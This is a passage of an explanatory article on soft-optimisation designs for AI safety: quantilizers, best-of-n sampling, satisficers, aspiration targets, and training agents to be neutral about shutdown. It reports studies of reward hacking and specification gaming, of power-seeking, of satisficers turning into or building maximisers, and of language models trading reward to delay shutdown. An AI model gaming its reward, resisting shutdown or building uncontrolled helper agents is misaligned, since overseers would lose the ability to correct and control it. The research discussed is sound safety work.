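With a KL penalty, a high enough score can still make a rare action common. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, proposed an agent with a fixed limit on this increase. A *quantilizer* samples from the best-scoring fraction *q* of its base distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a person and a maximiser if the base distribution reflects what people would do.

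The algorithm has three steps:

1. Rank the options from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the options' base probabilities until the total reaches *q*. If the last option would take the total past *q*, keep only the part that fits.
3. Divide the kept probabilities by *q*, so that they add up to 1, and pick an option at random with those probabilities.

With *q* = 1, the agent copies the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, the agent behaves more like a maximiser that considers only options with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

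### The limit on cost

The third step can't raise any option's probability by more than a factor of 1/*q*:

new probability ≤ base probability / *q*.

Taylor's guarantee follows from this. Suppose each option has a non-negative cost that the score leaves out. The expected cost is the sum of each option's probability times its cost. Quantilizing raises no probability in that sum by more than a factor of 1/*q*, so it can't raise the expected cost by more than that either. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of its base distribution, even if nobody knows what the costs are.

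The same limit applies to rare harmful actions. If the base policy takes such an action one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 takes it at most one time in 10,000, however highly a faulty reward scores it.

Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee achieves a higher average score. Suppose the designers know only that costs are never negative and that the base distribution's average cost is acceptable. A policy that makes any option more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution does would break the guarantee if that option carried all the cost. The same limit must therefore apply to every option, and a policy achieves the highest average score by raising the highest-scoring options to that limit first.

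*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the case where options can also be better than their scores suggest. If these hidden benefits are limited, a weaker guarantee still holds. If they are unlimited, ordinary behaviour might include large hidden harms and benefits that cancel out, and a quantilizer could keep the harms and discard the benefits. If harms are unlimited too, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

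### Moving the weight

In the three-plan example, the trusted operator picks Fast 5% of the time, Middle 90% and Careful 5%. At *w* = 0.49, the ranking is Careful, Fast, Middle. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 keeps Careful and Fast, which together make up exactly 10% of the operator's choices, and picks between them with equal probability. At *w* = 0.51, Fast and Careful swap places in the ranking, but the quantilizer still keeps both and picks them with the same probabilities, so the original cliff is gone.

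A new jump occurs at *w* = 0.5625, where Careful falls below Middle in the ranking. Above that weight, the quantilizer keeps Fast and enough of Middle to fill the other 5%. Careful drops from 50% to zero, and Middle rises from zero to 50%. Average speed rises from 6 to 7.75, and average caution falls from 6 to 3.75. A mirror-image jump occurs at 0.4375, where Fast and Middle swap places in the ranking.

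The size and position of the jumps depend on *q*:

| *q* | Probability that moves at *w* = 0.5 | Probability that moves at *w* = 0.5625 | Average score at *w* = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 6.08 |
| 0.08 | 25% | 37.5% | 6.02 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 50% | 6.00 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 25% | 5.75 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 5.55 |

At *q* = 0.05, the top plan makes up the entire fraction that the quantilizer samples from, so its behaviour flips exactly as a maximiser's does. At *q* = 1, the scores don't affect what it samples, so its behaviour never flips.

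A general limit on these jumps follows from the definition. A quantilizer's policy depends only on the ranking, so it stays exactly the same until two options swap places. Call them *a* and *b*, and suppose they are next to each other in the ranking. Together they take up the same part of the allowance in either order, so no other option is affected. If both fit in the allowance, or neither gets any of it, the swap changes nothing. Otherwise, the option that moves up can displace no more than its own base probability, and the one that moves down can lose no more than it had. So

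probability that moves ≤ smaller of the two base probabilities / *q*.

When Careful and Middle swap, the smaller base probability is 5%, so the limit is 50%, which is exactly how much moves.

Each jump is tiny when the base distribution is spread over many low-probability options. If it contains 1,000 options at 0.1% each, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks each of the best 100 with probability 1%, so a swap at the cut-off moves one percentage point of probability. As the weight changes, options cross the cut-off one by one and behaviour changes almost smoothly. A single swap can move half or all of the probability if there are only a few options, each with a high probability.

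However, options that change rank together act like one large option. A chatbot might have a thousand ways to phrase a refusal, each rare. If a change in weight lowers all their scores equally, they can all drop out of the best fraction at nearly the same point.

A second limit applies when no score changes by more than δ. The cut-off score then also moves by at most δ, so only options that scored within 2δ of the cut-off can enter or leave the top fraction. The probability that moves is at most the base probability of those options, divided by *q*. A quantilizer is therefore stable when few options score close to its cut-off, unlike a maximiser, which needs a clear gap below its best option.

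Removing the cliff at 0.5 also doesn't make the choice on each job more moderate. At 0.5, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses Fast or Careful every time, while the operator chooses one of them on only 10% of jobs. If Fast did hidden harm worth 2 points, the operator would lose an average of 0.1 points and the quantilizer 1.0, which is more than the 0.45 by which the quantilizer's average score exceeds the operator's. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey concludes that plain imitation is best for many reward functions. Quantilizing is worthwhile when some fairly common actions score much better than average.

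### Where the base distribution comes from

The guarantee is relative, so it is useful only if the base distribution is safe. A tenfold increase in risk may be acceptable if the original risk is one in a billion, but not if it is 5%.

Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a natural way to get a base distribution, which is to train a model on human writing and ask it how a good person would do the task. The model may instead imitate someone who only believes they are good, or a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant expert. Lowering *q* increases this danger because it favours unusually effective plans, which are further from what ordinary people do. The persona features in fine-tuned models make the worry more plausible.

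A very accurate model of one person has the opposite problem. If the model gives one action a 99.9% probability, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 must take that action at least 99% of the time, so it can hardly improve on the person.

Jermyn also objects to the amount of computation required. Finding an answer in the best thousandth takes about a thousand samples, and each further halving of *q* doubles that number. He concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. A commenter replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of agent, not to make the underlying models safer.

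Even a mostly safe base distribution can have bad actions among its highest-scoring ones. Suppose 1% of an operator's actions exploit a flaw in the scoring and therefore get the highest scores. These make up 10% of a quantilizer's choices at *q* = 0.1, half at *q* = 0.02 and all of them at *q* = 0.01. Raising *q* reduces their share but lets in more mediocre actions. If every high-scoring action exploits the flaw, no small value of *q* helps, and the developers need a better way to score actions.

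One commenter on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top tenth. That would exclude all the flawed actions in this example, and no action would become more than ten times as likely. Another commenter doubts that this would help much in practice, because they expect the lower band to contain bad actions too. The first commenter also asks whether a powerful AI could fill the top fraction with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan. It couldn't if the options are sampled from the trusted distribution, because each variation would then appear only as often as the trusted policy would produce it.

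### Compounding over many steps

According to MIRI, Taylor acknowledges in the paper that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This happens because the factor of 1/*q* can apply at every step. Near *w* = 0.5, the operator would choose Fast on ten jobs in a row about once in ten trillion times. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that chooses separately for each job would do so about once in a thousand times, which is 10¹⁰ times as often.

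This matters only if the harm comes from the combination of jobs, for example if a robot's brakes fail after ten rushed jobs in a row. If the hidden harm from each job simply adds up, the total is still at most ten times the operator's.

To keep the limit at ten for the whole sequence, the agent could use *q* = 0.79 for each job, since 0.79 to the tenth power is about 0.1. For a language model that writes 1,000 tokens, *q* would have to be about 0.998 per token, so the model would sample almost exactly from its base distribution.

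Another solution is to rank whole sequences and sample from the best tenth. Near *w* = 0.5, this agent would choose an extreme plan on about three of its ten jobs, instead of on all ten. But a small jump in behaviour would return at *w* = 0.5. All 45 orderings of two Careful jobs and eight Middle ones have the same total score, so they drop out of the best tenth together when *w* passes 0.5, and sequences with two Fast jobs replace them. This moves about 30% of the probability and raises the average speed by roughly half a point per job, compared with eight points for the maximiser.

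### Power-seeking

Some critics expect quantilizers to seek power, meaning resources or freedom from shutdown that would help with many goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the argument with Pac-Man, who can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and a maximiser stays alive in four of them because two of the three outcomes require survival.

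They prove that the same tendency holds for a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. With *q* = 2/3, for example, the quantilizer picks one of the two best outcomes with equal probability. It always survives under two of the six assignments and half of the time under the other four, so death is never more likely than survival.

But with that base distribution, an agent that ignored its goals would already survive two thirds of the time. The theorem doesn't contradict Taylor's guarantee, which compares the quantilizer with its base distribution. If a trusted operator would resist shutdown once in a million cases, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would do so at most once in 100,000 cases, whatever its goals. This bound again applies to a single choice, and the risk can compound over many steps.

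MIRI gives a similar answer to the worry that a quantilizer might build a maximiser to do its work. If people would almost never do that, the quantilizer will rarely do it either.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects this kind of counting altogether. Responding to an earlier theorem about optimal agents, Thorstad argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so how it would behave under most rearrangements of those values is little evidence of what it will do. The theorem is also not evidence about small changes in weights, because swapping the values of death and a cherry is a much larger change than moving a weight from 0.49 to 0.51.

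### Tests in simple environments

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt and colleagues, tested the idea in a gridworld. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and a corrupt tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilizing agent got a similar apparent reward and a much higher true reward, though its results varied more. An agent that chose evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile would average 0.45 with one goal tile and 0.72 with four, so the benefit depends on how many good options are near the top.

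Carey used three harder environments, in which the reward given to the agent differed from the designer's aim. A car earned reward for being far to the right instead of for finishing quickly, a hopping robot earned it for leaning forward, and a pinball player earned it for scoring points, even if it trapped the ball. In all three, agents that maximised the reward exploited the difference, and quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better at the task the designer intended.

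Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation, clearly beating it only in the hopping robot environment with *q* = 0.01 and doing somewhat worse in the other two. Carey had expected the best results in pinball, the only environment where the guarantee applied. The results may have differed from this expectation because the agents learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated a true quantilizer.

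### Best-of-*n* sampling in language models

Language models can approximate a quantilizer through best-of-*n* sampling. The model generates *n* answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system can return an answer only if the model generates it at least once, so the answer's probability rises by at most a factor of *n*. Best-of-*n* therefore has the same limit on hidden harm as a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*.

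Best-of-*n* sampling uses that limit less efficiently. With ten samples, the chosen answer is on average at the 91st percentile of the base distribution, compared with the 95th for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. About 35% of the time, the chosen answer falls outside the top tenth.

Best-of-*n* also responds differently from the quantilizer to a change in weight. In the three-plan example at *w* = 0.49, best-of-ten picks Careful 40% of the time, Fast 25% and Middle 35%. At *w* = 0.51, the figures for Careful and Fast swap, so 15% of the probability moves from Careful to Fast, whereas the quantilizer's policy stayed the same. With 100 samples, the agent picks Careful 99% of the time just below the tie and Fast 99% of the time just above it. A developer who increases *n* to get better answers therefore also makes the agent's behaviour change more at the tie.

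Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the reward model will overrate one of them. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, describe how performance commonly improves at first as *n* grows, then gets worse. They report that penalising unfamiliar answers substantially reduces the problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in models that turn images and instructions into actions, selection increasingly favoured candidates with overestimated scores as *n* grew.

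That study also tried soft best-of-*n*, which picks one of the samples at random but favours higher-scoring ones. It used 75 samples, four levels of randomness and 60 test cases, each repeated ten times. Soft selection helped modestly, but no single level of randomness was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian et al., 2026) found, in theory and experiments, that such smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor.

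Training can also use an answer's rank instead of its score. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards each answer by the share of the base model's answers that it beats, and adds a KL penalty with weight β. At the optimum, only the top 23% of answers become more likely with β = 0.1, the top 5% with β = 0.01 and the top 1% with β = 0.001. Since the reward can't exceed 1, the KL formula implies that no answer becomes more than about 1/β times as likely, if each answer is rare. This is nearly the same cap as that of a quantilizer with *q* = β. However, an answer's probability increases gradually with its rank instead of jumping at a cut-off.

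A closer approximation to a quantilizer would sample many answers and pick at random from the best tenth. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thinks this would be easy to build with today's language models but would perform too poorly to compete. Measuring how sensitive it is to the objective weights would take little compute, because the sampled answers don't depend on the weights. Researchers could generate 1,000 answers to each prompt once, score them on each objective and recalculate the top tenth at every weight, with no further training.

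## Satisficing, aspiration targets and incomplete preferences

A quantilizer's cut-off depends on how the options rank against each other. A *satisficer* instead accepts any option that reaches a fixed score. Suppose the agent in the three-plan example accepts any plan that scores at least 5. Middle always passes, with 5.5. Fast passes when *w* is at least 0.375, and Careful when *w* is at most 0.625. All three plans pass at both 0.49 and 0.51, so the flip at 0.5 disappears. But a small change in *w* can still change which plans are acceptable if it crosses 0.375 or 0.625.

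### Choosing among the plans that pass

The agent also needs a rule for choosing among acceptable plans, and this rule affects how large the jump is and at what value of *w* it happens. The table shows what happens as *w* rises from 0 to 1. If a rule lets the agent keep its current plan, the agent starts with Careful.

| Rule | Weight at the jump | Average speed before | Average speed after |
|---|---|---|---|
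| Equal chances (lower jump) | 0.375 | 3.75 | 5.83 |
| Equal chances (upper jump) | 0.625 | 5.83 | 7.75 |
| Keep the current plan; if it fails, take the best | 0.625 | 2 | 10 |
| Keep the current plan; if it fails, take the most similar | 0.625 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Always take the best | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |

If the agent chooses among acceptable plans with equal probability, losing Careful shifts a third of the probability to the other plans. With 100 acceptable plans, losing one would shift only 1%. But the agent would also be more likely to choose whichever kind of plan has the most versions. If it listed 99 variants of Fast alongside Middle and Careful, it would rush 98% of its jobs.

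An agent that keeps its current plan can still make the full eight-point jump, only later. Its behaviour also depends on its history. If a developer raises *w* from 0.60 to 0.63, the agent may switch from Careful to Fast. Returning *w* to 0.60 won't switch it back, because Fast passes there too. The developer would have to lower *w* below 0.375.

A satisficer's behaviour is also sensitive to its threshold. At *w* = 0.49, Fast scores 5.92, so raising the threshold from 5.90 to 5.95 excludes it, and the agent uses Careful for all jobs instead of half. With a threshold of 6.5, no plan passes when *w* is between 0.4375 and 0.5625. If the agent then falls back on the best plan, the original abrupt switch at *w* = 0.5 returns. Adding a point to every plan's score does not affect a maximiser or a quantilizer, but a satisficer with a threshold of 5 then drops Careful at *w* = 0.75 instead of 0.625.

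Thresholds can also change while a program runs. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes a 2009 analysis by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 software agents written by computer science students. The agents generally stopped searching on one variable once they found a good enough value, but what counted as good enough often changed during the search. In the three-plan example, lowering the threshold from 5 to 4.5 would let the Careful plan meet it at weights up to 0.6875.

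### Whether a satisficer would become a maximiser

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers an agent that is content once its expected score reaches a threshold. A maximiser of the same score would do at least as well on average, so the satisficer could reach its threshold by turning itself into one. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, this may be easier than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find a very reliable way to forbid this self-modification.

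A commenter gave an example in which an agent has to rewrite itself to meet its target. A contestant on a game show wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns that down. A satisficer would accept the 9, so before the toss her expected prize is only 8.5. A maximiser would turn down the 9 and get 10, which raises the expected prize to exactly 9.

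She could also reach 9 without rewriting anything, by choosing a whole strategy before the toss and sticking to it. She would then act like a maximiser in this game. In games where several strategies reach the threshold, she could still use her original rule to choose among them.

Another reply is to cap the score before averaging. If only the first 9 paperclips count, the expected score is 8.5 whether or not the agent holds out for 10. A cap also discourages extreme gambles. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, which is enough for the uncapped satisficer, but with the cap its expected score is almost zero. Armstrong answers that an agent with a capped score is already a maximiser, and that it might obsessively recount the paperclips it has.

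Armstrong's title overstates the argument. A satisficer whose current plan is acceptable has no reason either to become a maximiser or to avoid becoming one. Suppose building a maximiser were a fourth plan that scored above 5. Near *w* = 0.5, an agent that gives acceptable plans equal chances would choose it one time in four, while an agent that keeps its current plan would consider it only if the current plan stopped being acceptable. Commenters added that a satisficer unable to change its own code might build a separate maximiser, which could keep running after the satisficer had reached its goal.

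Turner and Tadepalli also apply their argument about power-seeking to satisficers. With a threshold of 3, a satisficing Pac-Man makes the same choices as the quantilizer with *q* = 2/3, so it survives equally often. Even agents that try to get the lowest possible score show the same tendency, so it isn't specific to satisficing.

### Aiming at a target

A satisficer accepts any score above its threshold, including the highest possible. An *aspiration* is a target level for each objective that an agent tries to hit but not exceed. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, develops algorithms for such targets. In the version described in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), the user specifies a set of acceptable average totals for the objectives. The agent never combines the objectives into one number,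 so it has no objective weights to change.

Suppose the target is an average speed of 6.1. An agent that uses a mixture policy of Fast and Careful needs to choose Fast with a probability *p* that satisfies

10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 6.1,

so *p* is 51.25%. Raising the target by 0.1 adds 1.25 percentage points, and the policy changes smoothly all the way from a target of 2 to a target of 10.

A speed target alone doesn't determine which plans the agent mixes. Choosing Fast 13.3% of the time and Middle otherwise also gives an average speed of 6.1. This mixture lowers average caution from 5.90 to 5.03, but it also lowers the standard deviation of speed across jobs from 4.0 to 1.5. If the agent chose between the two mixtures by a weighted sum of caution and variance, a tiny change in the weights at the tie would again flip its behaviour, raising the share of jobs done with Middle from zero to 87%.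 Dima and colleagues suggest using such secondary criteria only in a softmax-like rule that keeps some randomness, so the agent doesn't strictly maximise any of them.

Adding a target for caution leaves only one possible set of probabilities, but those probabilities can be very sensitive to the targets. If both targets are 6, the agent has to choose Fast half the time and Careful the other half. If both are 5.5, it has to choose Middle every time. Between these settings, lowering both targets by 0.1 raises Middle's share by 20 percentage points. If Middle scored 5.9 on both objectives, lowering both targets from 6 to 5.9 would raise its share from zero to 100%. The average results always change smoothly with the targets, but what the agent does on each job can change a great deal when very different policies have similar averages.

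The user can also set a target for how often something happens. If the agent may choose Fast on at most 15% of jobs, the mixture of Fast and Middle still reaches a speed of 6.1, but the mixture of Fast and Careful is no longer allowed. With a limit of 10%, the highest possible average speed is 5.95, so the agent can't meet both targets.

### Passing targets down

When a task has several steps, the agent must set a new target for the rest of the task after each one. Before it starts, it calculates which average totals it could achieve from each situation. At each step, it considers several actions and gives each a target that action can achieve. It then chooses among them with probabilities that make these targets average out to an acceptable total.

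For example, suppose the total speed over two jobs should be 12. If the agent chooses Fast for the first job, it has 2 left, so it must choose Careful for the second. If it starts with Careful, it must finish with Fast. If it starts with Middle, the second job has a target of 6.5, which it can meet on average by choosing Fast 56.25% of the time and Careful otherwise. Tossing a coin between Fast and Careful before each job would also give an average total of 12, but half the time the total would be 4 or 20.

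The first action can still change abruptly. If the target rises from 12 to 12.01, an agent that starts with Careful can no longer reach it, because it can get at most 12. With an exact target, the algorithm then never starts with Careful. Accepting a range of totals can make this change less abrupt, because the algorithm can give each action a narrower range and still keep the average acceptable.

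The initial target can also be an ordinary satisficing threshold, such as a total of at least 5. The acceptable range may shrink as the agent passes it on, and its upper end may then fall below the highest achievable total, so the agent avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer does. An upper limit also helps with Armstrong's objection, since an agent that maximised speed would average 10 and miss a target of 6.1. But the limit doesn't stop the agent from building a helper that hits the target by harmful means.

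No mixture of the three plans can average 6.5 on both speed and caution. The guarantee that Dima and colleagues prove applies only if at least some of the acceptable totals are achievable, so the designer has to decide what the agent does when none are. If the agent aims for the nearest achievable point, it chooses the coin toss between Fast and Careful, and its average results still change smoothly with the targets. If it maximises a weighted sum instead, the cliff at 0.5 returns. To avoid setting impossible targets, the user needs some idea of what is achievable. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* points out that Reinhard Selten, an economist who developed a theory of how people adjust their aspirations, left open where the first aspiration comes from.

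The evidence for these agents is mostly mathematical. The proof assumes a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state, and an agent that has a model of how its actions affect that environment. Numerical tests by Dima and colleagues, in random environments with two actions at each step, suggest that the computation needed to prepare the algorithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of objectives. The tests did not measure how the agent's behaviour responds to a change in targets. The researchers also report preliminary experiments suggesting that a version with one objective can learn its policy by reinforcement learning.

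### Leaving some plans unranked

A designer who is unsure of the right weight can give the agent a range of weights instead of targets. Suppose the agent prefers one plan to another only if the first scores higher at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Careful beats Fast by 6.8 to 5.2 at 0.4, and Fast beats Careful by the same scores at 0.6, so the agent has no preference between them. Moving the range to 0.42 to 0.62 doesn't change this, because the agent prefers Fast only when the whole range is above 0.5.

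This differs from indifference at a tie, where even the smallest bonus for Fast would settle the choice. With the range from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent prefers Fast to Careful only if Fast's bonus is more than 1.6. Decision theorists call such a lack of preference a preferential gap, and preferences with such gaps incomplete.

The jumps now occur where an end of the range crosses a tie. Suppose the range is always 0.2 wide, and the agent chooses with equal probability among the plans that no other plan beats throughout the range. When the centre of the range is between 0.4625 and 0.5375, all three plans are unbeaten, and the average speed is 5.83. Above 0.5375, Fast beats Middle, so the agent chooses only between Fast and Careful, and the average speed is 6. Above 0.6, Fast also beats Careful, and the average speed jumps to 10.

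The largest jump is therefore half the size of the maximiser's, and it happens at 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the agent kept its current plan whenever it had no preference, it would make the full jump from Careful to Fast at 0.6. A wider range would move the jump further from 0.5 without making it smaller. The range works much like a satisficer's threshold, which can also move a jump but shrinks it only under some rules for choosing among acceptable plans.

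### Training an agent to choose at random

To stop agents from resisting shutdown, researchers have trained them to choose at random between options that differ in value. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences. It describes the goal as an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown, and that otherwise does its job.

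In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) aimed for an agent that has no preference between runs of different lengths but reliably chooses the best among runs of the same length. They define an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

They tested the idea in small gridworlds with coins and a button that delays shutdown. In their main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button, and the longer run gives it time to reach a more valuable coin. The agent played the same gridworld 64 times in a row, and earned this reward for each coin:

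reward = 0.9^(times it has chosen this run length − average for all lengths) × (coin value / most it could collect in a run of this length).

After seven long runs and three short ones, the average is five runs per length, so the reward for another long run is multiplied by 0.81 and the reward for a short one by 1.23. Because the agent can't remember its earlier runs, it can't alternate between lengths, and training pushes it towards choosing at random. Dividing the coins it collects by the most it could collect at that length removes any advantage that a long run has from offering more coins.

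Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents this way for 131,072 runs each, and another ten with an ordinary reward for coins. They measured how randomly the agents chose between run lengths by the entropy in bits, where 1 means an even split. The specially trained agents averaged 0.9945, equivalent to a split of about 54 to 46. The ordinary agents averaged 0.199, equivalent to choosing one length about 97% of the time. Given the lengths they chose, the specially trained agents collected 90.0% of the available coin value, and the ordinary agents 93.6%.

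In a further test, closer to a weight sweep, Thornley and colleagues removed the division from the reward and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while the other stayed at 1. An agent that maximised coin value would switch from one length to the other as soon as the values crossed. Across the hundredfold range from 0.1 to 10, the entropy of the specially trained agents stayed above 0.5, so they still chose each length at least 11% of the time.

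The researchers also report signs of a preferential gap. Agents chose at random between a short run with a coin worth 1 and a long run, whether the long run's coin was worth 1 or 2. Yet they reliably preferred the long run with the coin worth 2 to the long run with the coin worth 1. However, a separate agent learned each gridworld, so no single agent showed the whole pattern.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. The entropy of the specially trained agents' choice of length was about 0.75, compared with zero for ordinary agents. The specially trained agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose, 74% against 64% to 67%. Cullen and colleagues suspect that randomness kept these agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely.

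A later account of the work, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes fine-tuning two language models on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about tasks with short and long runs. It then tests whether the models would give up some reward to make an early shutdown less likely. Suppose a run is equally likely to be short, with a reward of 10, or long, with a reward of 50. The model can accept lower rewards of 8 and 48 to raise the chance of a long run to 90%. This trade raises the expected reward from 30 to 44, so a maximiser would accept it. A neutral agent would not, because the trade makes it worse off at each length.

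| Measure | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Questions where paying is the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The models had not trained on questions about accepting losses, so their training generalised to a new kind of choice. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, predicted this by proving that a lack of preference between run lengths, together with other conditions, leads to neutrality. A fully neutral agent ignores how much more a long run is worth, but it is still sensitive to another kind of small change, because a loss or gain of 0.01 at every length would determine its choice. In control tests, Qwen leaned towards delaying shutdown when this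 was better at each length, was close to indifferent when it was neither better nor worse, and leaned slightly against it when it was worse. Llama overgeneralised and was reluctant to delay shutdown even when this was better at each length.

The researchers read the answer probabilities directly from the models. At temperature zero, the models would always give the most likely answer rather than choose at random.

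The experiments show that training can make agents choose randomly between options of unequal value. But these agents lacked preferences between run lengths, not between ways of weighing speed against caution, so the experiments don't show that an agent can learn to ignore a shift in objective weights.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that neutral agents give up too much, because they choose between short and long runs at random however many more coins the long run offers. If a short run is worth 1 and a long one 100, an even split averages 50.5, while a maximiser would get 100. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable, although with two lengths, an evenly split agent that does its best at each length always averages at least half of what a maximiser would collect. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss,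 but argue that an agent that reliably chose the longer run might also resist shutdown.

The worry about satisficers that build maximisers applies here too. In a reply published with the later account, one of the researchers concedes that a neutral agent would build other agents if doing so looked good enough at every run length. Exact copies would also be neutral, and a neutral agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide what it was building, so people would probably notice.
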